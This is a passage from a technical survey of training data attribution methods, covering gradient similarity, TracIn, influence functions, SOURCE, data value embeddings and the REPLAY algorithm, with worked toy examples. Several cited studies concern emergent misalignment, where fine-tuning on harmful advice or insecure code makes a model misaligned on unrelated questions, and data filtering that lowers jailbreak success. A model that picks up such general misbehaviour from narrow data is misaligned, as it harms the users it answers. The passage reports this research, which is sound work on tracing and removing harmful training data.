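A model with two parameters shows how the versions differ. It predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, its loss is half the squared error, and both parameters start at 0. Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1, example B has input (0, 1) and target −1, and the query has input (1, 1) and target 2. At the start, A's gradient is (−1, 0) and the query's is (−2, −2). Their inner product is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 a step on A should lower the query's loss by 0.2. The loss actually falls from 2 to 1.805, a drop of 0.195. If training uses A, B, A and B in turn, and saves a checkpoint after the second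 and fourth steps, the scores are:

| Version | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal (actual drops in loss) | 0.371 | −0.371 |
| First-order, every step | 0.380 | −0.362 |
| Two checkpoints | 0.342 | −0.342 |

A is a proponent and B an opponent. They cancel, and the query's loss ends at 2, where it began.

In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order prediction of the change in loss from a step and the actual change. A checkpoint from the middle of the run reproduced the scores computed from every step better than the last checkpoint did, since gradients become small once the loss flattens out.

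An example's self-influence is its score against itself, which is the squared length of its gradient summed over the checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues used it to look for wrong labels. They relabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with the incorrect label that a trained model scored highest, then ranked all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

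### Large gradients and cosine similarity

Self-influence finds mislabeled examples because the model fits them badly and their gradients are large. For other queries, large gradients are a problem because the inner product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A long gradient can therefore score highly even if it points in a largely different direction from the query's. For a query with gradient (1, 1), a training example with the same gradient scores 2, while one with gradient (10, −5) scores 5, although its cosine with the query is only 0.32.

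Pruthi and colleagues noticed that misclassified examples ranked as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated queries, and they filtered these examples out before reading the lists. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) reports the same problem for influence functions, so including the curvature doesn't fix it. Replacing the inner product with the cosine, which ignores length, gave better results. A simple control in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is to rank examples by gradient length alone, without a query. If that ranking does about as well as the query-based one, the query-based ranking mostly reflects gradient length.

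The cosine has its own drawbacks. In SGD, an example with a larger gradient moves the parameters further, so the cosine, which ignores gradient length, does not estimate any change in loss. It also favours very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, and for factual queries to a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten had no finite verb. One was "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the sentence contains little else.

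Even the direction of a gradient may reflect an example's format more than its subject. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same kind of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different kinds of format had a cosine similarity near zero. A high cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that examples share a subject or skill. This isn't necessarily a fault in the gradients, since examples in the right format often do improve benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

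### The case for leaving out curvature

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that damping already pushes influence functions towards the plain inner product. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, damping of 100 reduces the difference between the two directions from a hundredfold to about 10%. An influence function with that much damping gives nearly the same result as comparing gradients but takes more computation.

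They tested this on photographs with real labelling mistakes by human annotators. They removed the 5% of training images that each method rated most harmful, retrained the network, and averaged its accuracy over five datasets:

| Method used to choose the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None removed | 80.90% |
| TracIn over several checkpoints | 80.07% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
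| Inner product at the final parameters | 82.27% |

The inner product's lead over LiSSA is too small to mean much, but the inner product ran more than 100 times faster. Summing its scores over several checkpoints gave worse results than removing no training examples. Yang and colleagues think that scores from different stages of training cancel one another, which is hard to reconcile with Pruthi and colleagues' preference for earlier checkpoints. They also warn that the inner product can fail on undertrained models, whose gradients are noisy.

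The best recent evidence on language models comes from Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful data starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. To build the query, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its alignment score and the average for that question. This cancels what the answers have in common, such as being written in English.

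Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made little difference. Each result comes from 12 retrainings with different seeds and data orders, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On this dataset and two others, cosine similarity at the last checkpoint did nearly as well as EK-FAC. Paulo and colleagues then used the cosine alone for ten more models because it was much faster.

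Some failures of gradient comparison are also unrelated to curvature. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. In one setting with many distracting documents, the plain inner product found 1% of the right documents. The usual training loss multiplies a token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so a fact the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the score. When Yu and colleagues divided out this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the inner product found all of the right documents. But the corrected gradients are not the ones that changed the parameters during training, so the method is better regarded as a way of finding sources than as a measure of their influence.

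Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, or from removing a sizeable share of the data at once. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch and found that gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods they compared, behind K-FAC and TrackStar, which also rescales gradients. It is still unclear whether curvature matters more in pretraining in general, or only in tests like theirs.

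### From gradients to activations

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) simplified the calculation further. They first changed the query from the loss on a particular answer to the strength of a trait such as "evil", measured along a direction $v$ in the activations (the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next). Concept Influence itself is an ordinary influence function for this query and keeps the inverse curvature, estimated with EK-FAC.

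The cheap versions come from dropping terms. Without the curvature, the score is

$$v^\top J_q J_z^\top\,\nabla_a\ell(z)$$

where $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the activations, and $J_q$ and $J_z$ record how the activations for the query and the example depend on the parameters. Kowal and colleagues replace $J_qJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix to save computation, which leaves $v^\top\nabla_a\ell(z)$. They approximate this in turn by the Projection Difference, which measures how much further the training answer's activations lie along $v$ than those of the model's own answer to the same prompt. The Vector Filter skips the model's own answer and measures only the training example.

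They call these first-order approximations, but replacing $J_qJ_z^\top$ removes the parameters from the calculation. The Vector Filter measures how strongly the model represents the trait in a text, but it does not estimate what training on the text would change.

To test the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematics with deliberate mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained, and had another model rate the results. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The versions that need less compute also beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On the flawed mathematics, which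 looked nothing like the test questions, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |

The times for the two slow methods exclude the time spent estimating the inverse curvature, so the real gap is wider. But only the Vector Filter achieved the twentyfold speed-up, and it was the version that failed most badly when the data changed.

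The Vector Filter did very well on an ordinary dataset of conversations with an assistant. Training a base model on the whole dataset raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

### When only the ranking matters

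Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, keep the gradients but compress them heavily. They use only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and reduce each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Embedding all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They started from a method called LoRIF but dropped its curvature correction, reasoning that they only needed to rank examples for removal, not produce calibrated estimates.

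This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because curvature can also change the ranking. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), two examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the curvatures in the two directions are 10 and 0.1. The inner products with the query's gradient are 2 and 1, but weighting by the inverse curvature changes them to 0.2 and 10, which reverses the order. Reddy and colleagues tested four other ways of saving computation, but in those tests they did not compare rankings with and without the curvature correction.

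The case for their shortcut therefore depends on how well its rankings work. They first tested whether the gradients of insecure code examples were closer to the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers than those of matching secure code examples were. Given one example of each kind, the insecure one scored higher 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance.

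They then removed the fifth of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, and trained three small models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an attack that appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request:

| Model | All data | Filtered by a language model's safety ratings | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
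| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The models mostly kept their other abilities. This result is useful for cleaning datasets, but it bears less directly on attribution, because the gradients came from a different model than the three that were trained. Paulo and colleagues found that scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

### Training on the output instead

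The inner product is the same whichever gradient comes first. A small step on the query therefore changes the training example's loss by as much as a step on the example would change the query's. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use this symmetry to avoid computing a gradient for every training example:

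1. Take a text that the model generated, and make ten updates that lower its loss.
2. Go back to the original model, and make ten updates that raise the text's loss.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both altered models.
4. Rank the examples by the absolute difference between the two losses.

For one small step in each direction, the difference is twice the first-order effect, and the second-order errors cancel. The method still uses some curvature information, because each update divides the gradient by an average of squared gradients, which is a rough estimate of the curvature for each parameter. Taking the absolute value also removes the distinction between proponents and opponents. Each new query requires another two passes over the training data, whereas stored gradients can be reused for many queries.

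Berdoz and colleagues tested it on small GPT-2-type models. Their main measure was how much the probability of the generated text changed after one gradient step on the top-ranked examples. For a model trained on Wikipedia, with the top three examples, lowering the loss alone gave a change of 22.5%, raising it alone gave 83.4%, and combining them gave 101.2%. This test favours any method built on the first-order argument, because that argument describes the effect of a single gradient step. They also retrained a model without the chosen examples, and the loss on the generated text rose more than with the competing methods. The retraining result is better evidence, but it covers only four texts.

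### What happens to an early change

TracIn scores a training step by its immediate effect on the query's loss. Suppose two examples each move the model's parameters by the same amount early in training, one along a steep direction of the loss and the other along a shallow one. If the query's gradient is equally large in both directions, the two examples get equal scores, even though later steps soon erase the movement along the steep direction and leave most of the movement along the shallow one.

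When later steps pull the parameter back and undo the first push, the query's loss rises, and TracIn attributes that rise to the examples in those later batches. The total is still right, but an individual example's score can be far from its leave-one-out effect. Pruthi and colleagues accept this because their goal was to explain how the loss changed between the start and end of a run. Under that definition, both copies of the duplicated poem get credit for what the model learned from them. Comparing gradients only at the final parameters loses more information because, like an influence function, it ignores when the model saw an example.

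Hara and colleagues had already traced how a change to the parameters carries through later training steps, which requires the curvature at those steps. Pruthi and colleagues thought the same method could help compute TracIn's ideal score, but set it aside because that score requires knowing the query during training.

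## The view that every later training step matters

Hara and colleagues defined influence by rerunning training without one example, and they called the resulting difference in the parameters SGD-influence. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, narrowed the question to one use of the example at one step. Let $z$ be in the batch at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, and let $\theta'_T$ be the final parameters of a rerun that omits $z$ at step $s$ and is otherwise identical. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect on a query $f$ is:

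$$f(\theta'_T)-f(\theta_T)$$

The two definitions agree if training uses each example only once, as is common for large language models. Measuring the effect exactly would require repeating the rest of the run for each example, so both groups estimate it.

### Carrying a change through later steps

Let $d_t=\theta'_t-\theta_t$ be the gap between the two runs. The rerun leaves out the gradient of $z$ at step $s$ but still divides by the original batch size, so right after that step the gap is:

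$$d_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

From then on both runs use the same batches. If $L_t$ is the average loss on batch $B_t$, each later step changes the gap by the difference between the two runs' gradients:

$$d_{t+1}=d_t-\eta_t\big(\nabla L_t(\theta'_t)-\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big)$$

While the gap is small, that difference is roughly $H_t d_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by $I-\eta_tH_t$, and by the end of training:

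$$\theta'_T-\theta_T\;\approx\;(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)$$

With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the gap by $1-0.1\times2=0.8$. After ten steps $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of the original change remains. Other curvatures give very different results:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps |
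|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 11% | less than a billionth |
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 98% | 82% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.2 | 1.02 | 122% | 724% |

TracIn has no such factors. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, point out that reordering the steps would not change its sum. They write the change in the final parameters as two sums. The first adds up the direct pushes from the example, and the second subtracts, at every step, the learning rate times the curvature times the change accumulated so far. TracIn's derivation contains only the first sum. In the first row of the table, the direct push counts as 1, and after ten steps the second sum has removed 0.89 of it.

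Computing the long product separately for every example would be very slow. Hara and colleagues start from the query and work backwards:

1. Set $u$ to the query's gradient at the final parameters.
2. At the last step, take the dot product of $u$ with each example's gradient and multiply it by $\eta_t/|B_t|$. This is the example's score for that step.
3. Replace $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$ and go back one step.
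4. Repeat until the start of training, adding up the scores of any example that appears more than once.

Step 3 needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, so it can be done without computing the full matrix. One backward pass scores every training example for a single query, and each new query requires another pass.

Hara and colleagues checked the scores on sets of 200 training examples by rerunning training without each example in turn. The table gives Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, averaged over 100 random draws of the data. The neural networks had only two layers of eight units.

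| Data | Model | SGD-influence | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Newsgroup posts | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Census records | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence was better in every row, but the agreement was only moderate for two of the three networks, even though the estimate used the true Hessian of every batch.

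A version that needs less computation traces only the last of 20 passes through the data. Removing the examples it picked improved image classifiers about as much as removing those picked by tracing the whole run. In the main test, however, the retrained networks used all the data for the first 19 passes and left out the chosen examples only in the last, which favours a method that traces only that pass.

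### The influence function as a limiting case

The unrolled estimate has no inverse Hessian in it, but one appears when the same example comes back again and again. Keep the single parameter with learning rate 0.1 and curvature 2, and let the example add a push of 0.1 at every step. The latest push is still whole, the one before it has shrunk to 0.08, the one before that to 0.064, and so on. Over an endless run the total is:

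$$0.1\,(1+0.8+0.8^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.8}=0.5$$

This is $1/h$ for a curvature $h$ of 2. The learning rate has cancelled out, because a larger one makes each push bigger and also makes it fade sooner. With many parameters the same series gives:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\eta\,(I-\eta H)^k\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

In a dataset of $n$ examples, each example's gradient has weight $1/n$ in the average, so the sum becomes $\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, which is the influence function's estimate of how removing $z$ changes the parameters. LiSSA uses the same series to invert the Hessian, in effect simulating endless training around the final parameters.

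The series converges only if the curvature is positive in every direction and the learning rate is small enough. It also requires the gradient and the Hessian to stay the same throughout. Wang and colleagues reach the same limit by averaging over all the steps at which an example might have appeared, but they have to assume that every checkpoint equals the final one, which they think almost never holds in practice. Unrolling doesn't need this assumption, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists unrolling's independence from convergence as an advantage over influence functions.

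Real runs also end. After $K$ steps the one-parameter sum has reached only $(1-(1-\eta h)^K)/h$, which for small learning rates is close to $(1-e^{-\eta Kh})/h$. A run of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 gives these values, next to an influence function with damping of 0.1:

| Curvature $h$ | 100 steps | Damped, $1/(h+0.1)$ | Undamped, $1/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5 | 10 |
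| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | undefined |

In a steep direction, 100 steps are enough to reach the limit. In a flat direction, nothing counteracts the example's pushes, so they add up to $100\times0.1=10$. Damping has nearly the same effect if it equals $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives this value. The derivation gives meaning to a constant that researchers otherwise tune by hand, because more damping corresponds to a shorter run.

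### SOURCE: a run in a few segments

Exact unrolling needs the parameters at every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest model anyone had applied it to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It estimates both from saved checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the curvature.

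For segment $i$, let $K_i$ be the number of steps, $\eta_i$ the average learning rate, $H_i$ the average Hessian and $g_i$ the average gradient of the example. The fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment is $S_i=e^{-\eta_iK_iH_i}$, a matrix that shrinks steep directions and leaves flat ones almost alone. With $m$ segments, the estimated effect of removing the example is:

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{m}S_m\cdots S_{i+1}\,(I-S_i)H_i^{-1}g_i$$

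The last part of each term is the example's contribution during segment $i$, and the matrices before it carry that contribution through the remaining segments. With a single segment, the formula is roughly a damped influence function.

A one-parameter run with two segments of ten steps each shows how SOURCE differs from an influence function. The learning rate is 0.1, the example's gradient is 1 throughout, and the curvature is 2 in the first segment and 0.5 in the second. Leaving aside the factor $1/n$, the first segment contributes $(1-e^{-2})/2=0.43$. The second keeps 61% of that, or 0.26, and adds 0.79, so SOURCE gives 1.05. An influence function computed from the final curvature gives $1/0.5=2$. If the example were only in the first segment's data, SOURCE would give 0.26 and the influence function would still give 2.

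Accounting for later training steps ought to help most when training has separate stages, and one experiment tested this directly. Networks trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to trace the finished network's behaviour on 30-degree digits back to the first stage. SOURCE did better than influence functions, which can't separate the stages and so could only be applied to all the images as one dataset. SOURCE also did better on networks that stopped after three passes through data with 30% of the labels corrupted, where influence functions did worse than even TracIn.

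In the ordinary tests, with models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments. It had the highest LDS in every comparison based on a single trained model. When each method could average its scores over ten models, SOURCE lost its lead only on CIFAR-10. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as an influence function, or three times if the parameters within each segment are averaged first.

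The saving comes with a loss of detail, because SOURCE estimates the average effect of using an example somewhere in a segment. It doesn't require the exact step, and it can't distinguish two copies of a passage in the same segment. Simplifying further seems to make attributions worse. An earlier method, HYDRA, has a fast version that sets every Hessian to zero, but a comparison in the SOURCE experiments showed that an accurate Hessian was important for good attributions.

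### Data value embedding: one vector per example

Wang and colleagues keep the individual steps. Because most of the unrolled formula does not involve the query, they save computation by carrying the example's gradient through all later steps only once. They call the resulting vector the example's data value embedding. The score for any query is the dot product of this vector with the query's gradient at the final parameters.

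To avoid computing Hessians, they replace each $H_t$ with the average of $gg^\top$ over the batch, where $g$ is an example's gradient. They call this a Gauss-Newton approximation, although it uses the real labels, for which the two are not equal in general. Multiplying by such a matrix takes only dot products between gradients. If $g_s(z)$ is the gradient of $z$ at step $s$, and $e_t(z')$ is the embedding of an example $z'$ used at a later step $t$, the formula becomes:

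$$e_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\Big(g_s(z)-\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(g_t(z')\cdot g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(z')\Big)$$

Every embedding depends only on later ones, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of training:

1. At the last step, each embedding is the example's gradient times the learning rate, divided by the batch size.
2. For every example in that batch, add $e\,g^\top$ to a running matrix $M$, which starts at zero.
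3. One step earlier, compute each embedding as $\frac{\eta}{|B|}(g-Mg)$, then update $M$ in the same way.
4. Continue to the first step.

Suppose a model trains for three steps on one example each, with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients of 2, 1 and 2. The third example's embedding is $0.1\times2=0.2$, which makes $M=0.2\times2=0.4$. The second example's embedding is $0.1\times(1-0.4)=0.06$, which raises $M$ to 0.46. The first example's embedding is $0.1\times(2-0.92)=0.108$. The first and third examples have the same gradient, but the first has about half as much influence on the final parameter because the later steps partly cancelled its effect.

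Under the formula, a later example also reduces the influence of an earlier one when their gradients point the same way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text on quantum computing that appears early in training. If many more texts on the subject follow, the first has little effect on the final model, since the model would have learned the same things from the others, but its influence lasts if it remains one of only a few.

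For a large model, the full vectors would take too much space, so the method compresses each gradient by random projection and treats the layers separately. It also has to save gradients for every example during training. In return, the embeddings are quick to compute. On one A100 processor, the method handled 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, a fast implementation of influence functions that has to recompute every training gradient at the final parameters.

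On a small digit classifier, with full gradients, the scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects of removing an example, whether from only the last pass or from every pass. Influence functions give the same score in both cases and correlated only weakly with the true effects. The recursion assumes SGD, however, and Wang and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Adam. Deng and colleagues have since derived AdamW-influence, a version for AdamW.

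### Three phases in a language model's training

Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. They computed the average influence of each training batch on the final model's loss on validation text. The scores started very high, fell and stayed low for a long stretch of early and middle training, and then rose gradually until the end.

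They explain the first phase by the size of the gradients, which are large at the start and shrink quickly. Early examples move the parameters a long way, and later ones are too weak to fully reverse that movement. In the middle phase, gradients are more even in size, so an example's influence depends more on how much similar text comes after it. Examples near the end have the least text after them. When they followed groups of examples from checkpoint to checkpoint, the influence of the earliest group dropped sharply but stayed above that of later groups. Examples from the middle started with less influence and eventually fell below later ones.

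Wang and colleagues distinguish this loss of influence from catastrophic forgetting, in which later, different material overwrites what a model has learned. An example loses the most influence when the later material resembles it. The model may retain what the example taught, but it would now have learned this even without the example.

The curve shows influence divided by the learning rate, which makes batches easier to compare. But a batch's actual contribution also depends on the learning rate when the model trained on it.

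The pattern suggested a way to choose training data with less computation. One selection method builds each batch from examples whose gradients resemble those of validation text, but it is slow because it needs extra gradients at every step. Wang and colleagues retrained the model using this method only in the early and late phases, which together made up less than half of the run, and chose data at random in between. The result was almost as good as with selection throughout. Selecting only in the opening phase, under 4% of the run, still gave about half of the improvement.

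This is useful evidence because it comes from new training runs and does not depend on the embeddings being accurate for individual examples. It supports the claim that timing matters on average, but gives less support to the score of any particular passage, since the selection method used cosine similarity and not the embeddings.

### Identical copies and different seeds

The simplest argument for tracing the training run is that influence functions give the same score to an early copy of a passage and a late one. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes influence functions unsuitable for language models that go through their data once, because the order of the data then changes each example's effect. The Pythia result suggests that the difference in effect between two such copies can be large.

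A low score for the early copy could be misread as a sign that the model had not trained on it. In one of their examples, GPT-2 trained on a set of Wikipedia articles for three passes, and the query was an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. At the end of the second and third passes, that passage was the most influential one for its own copy, as expected. At the end of the first pass, a different text about the history of war ranked higher, because the passage had appeared in the stretch of training where scores were low. The model had trained on the passage, but similar texts that came later had made it replaceable, so its score was low. Pruthi and colleagues raised the same difficulty about leaving out one of two copies.

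The main objection to the run-specific view is that its answers may not hold for any other run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* says that the effect of removing data on a single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic", so SOURCE estimates the average effect over different choices of batches. In the three-step example, moving the first passage to the end would nearly double its influence, and a new seed reorders millions of passages. In the SOURCE experiments, when a single example was removed and the effect was averaged over retrainings with different seeds, every method's correlation with the measured effect dropped sharply, probably because noise from retraining hid most of the true effect.

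Wang and colleagues answer that a company that has deployed a model wants to know about that model. This seems right when the goal is to find out why one model behaves as it does. But a developer may instead be deciding whether to license a dataset for the next model, which will have a different seed and probably a different data order. An effect that disappears when the data is reshuffled is of little use for that decision, however accurately it was measured.

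### Errors that build up over a run

Even for a single run, the unrolled formula is accurate only while the original run and the rerun stay close together, because it uses curvature measured along the original path. Hara and colleagues proved a limit on the error for neural networks, but the limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for a long run. Wang and colleagues proved a limit that does not grow with the length of the run. Their proof assumes that the curvature declines during training and that longer runs use lower learning rates, so that the learning rates always add up to less than a fixed total. This second assumption is optimistic for pretraining, since it means that a longer run doesn't move the parameters any further.

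Schioppa and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their experiments with BERT, a language model, and ResNet image classifiers, the gap between the original and altered runs grew faster than linearly with the number of steps. Influence estimates became less accurate as training went on, even with all randomness removed. They conclude that these estimates can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps but not of full retraining. Within that limit, they found that a few extra training steps on influential examples were enough to correct a model's wrong predictions.

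Deng and colleagues found that, after they corrected for the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. They also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example from the original run alone. Its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true size of the error, so users could at least use it to identify which scores not to trust.

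Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, found that compression by random projection noticeably reduces the accuracy of data value embedding. They also considered the original SGD-influence too slow for general use. Their alternative, Diff-In, sums the changes in an example's influence from one training step to the next. Each change involves the product of the Hessian with a gradient, which they approximate by comparing gradients at two nearby parameter settings. They used Diff-In to undo the effect of corrupted examples on a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on school mathematics problems. The repaired model scored within 2.4 percentage points of one retrained without those examples.

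Deng and colleagues compared ways of choosing data during training that add up an example's estimated effects over a set number of later steps. A short or moderate number of steps often worked as well as tracing effects to the end of the run, and sometimes better, because the estimates had fewer steps over which to become inaccurate. The best number of steps increased as the learning rate fell.

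## The view that the run should be replayed exactly

Most methods that trace an example through later training steps simplify something, such as the optimizer, the curvature or the number of steps. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, instead treats the whole training run as one function of the data and differentiates that function exactly, which requires rerunning the training.

### The final model as a function of the data weights

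MAGIC gives each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss whenever the model trains on it. A weight of 1 means normal training, and a weight of 0 removes the example. If everything else about the run stays the same, the weights alone determine the final parameters $\theta(w)$ and therefore the value of the query, $F(w)=f(\theta(w))$. The derivatives of $F$ with respect to all the weights make up the metagradient. MAGIC uses them to predict the result of any other weighting, where $\mathbf 1$ stands for all weights equal to 1:

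$$F(w)\;\approx\;F(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i}(\mathbf 1)\,(w_i-1)$$

We predict the value of $F$ without a group of examples by subtracting their derivatives from $F(\mathbf 1)$. Unlike a classical influence function, the metagradient describes the parameters that training actually reached, so we can compute it without assuming that they are at a minimum and without an inverse Hessian.

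Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and whose final value is the query. It trains by SGD with a learning rate of 0.5, for one step on example A, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$, and then one step on example B, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$. If the losses are weighted by $w_A$ and $w_B$, the parameter ends at $F=2w_A+w_B-w_Aw_B$, which is 2 when both weights are 1. The derivative there is 1 for A and 0 for B, so MAGIC correctly predicts that the parameter would end at 1 without A and at 2 without B.

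### The REPLAY algorithm

Nobody can write out such a formula for a real network, but a computer can find its derivatives one training step at a time. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm for this called REPLAY. It works with the full training state, which for AdamW consists of the parameters and both moments. Let $\Delta$ stand for the derivative of the query with respect to that state. REPLAY goes through the run backwards:

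1. Train the model, and set $\Delta$ to the query's gradient at the final state.
2. Load the state from just before the last step, along with that step's batch. Differentiate the update to find how each example's weight affected the new state, and multiply by $\Delta$. The result is each example's score for that step.
3. Differentiate the same update with respect to the old state, and multiply by $\Delta$. The result is the new $\Delta$, which gives the query's dependence on the state one step earlier.
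4. Go back one step and repeat until the start, adding up the scores of any example that appears more than once.

In the toy model, $\Delta$ starts at 1. B's gradient was zero when the model trained on it, so B scores 0. The second step halves any earlier change in the parameter, so $\Delta$ becomes 0.5. Raising A's weight by one unit moves the parameter by 2 at the first step, so A scores $0.5\times2=1$.

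This is the backward pass that Hara and colleagues used for SGD, extended to the optimizer's moments. It also captures effects that reach later steps only through the moments, as in the earlier AdamW example.

The backward pass needs every state in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. For a model with a billion parameters, one AdamW state takes 12 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing 1,024 of them would take about 12 terabytes. REPLAY stores a few states and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves only the state at the start of each. When the backward pass reaches a segment, REPLAY trains through it again, divides it into $k$ smaller segments, and repeats this until each segment is a single step. It deletes states once it has used them.

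For a run of $T$ steps, this takes at most about $k\log_kT$ stored states and the equivalent of $1+\log_kT$ training runs. With 1,024 steps, the choice of $k$ gives:

| Segments, $k$ | States stored at once | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 |

These figures leave out the differentiation. Each training step contains a backward pass to compute gradients, and REPLAY has to differentiate through that pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself. Engstrom and colleagues also needed 32-bit arithmetic and could not use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training. Ilyas and Engstrom say that, in practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training.

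### What must stay fixed

Recomputing a state only works if training is deterministic. If the second pass through a segment differs from the first, the derivatives describe a different run. A replay therefore needs:

- the initial parameters, and the optimizer state if the replay starts partway through a run
- the examples in each batch and the order of the batches
- the random seeds for data augmentation and any other random part of training
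- the learning rates, the other settings and the training code.

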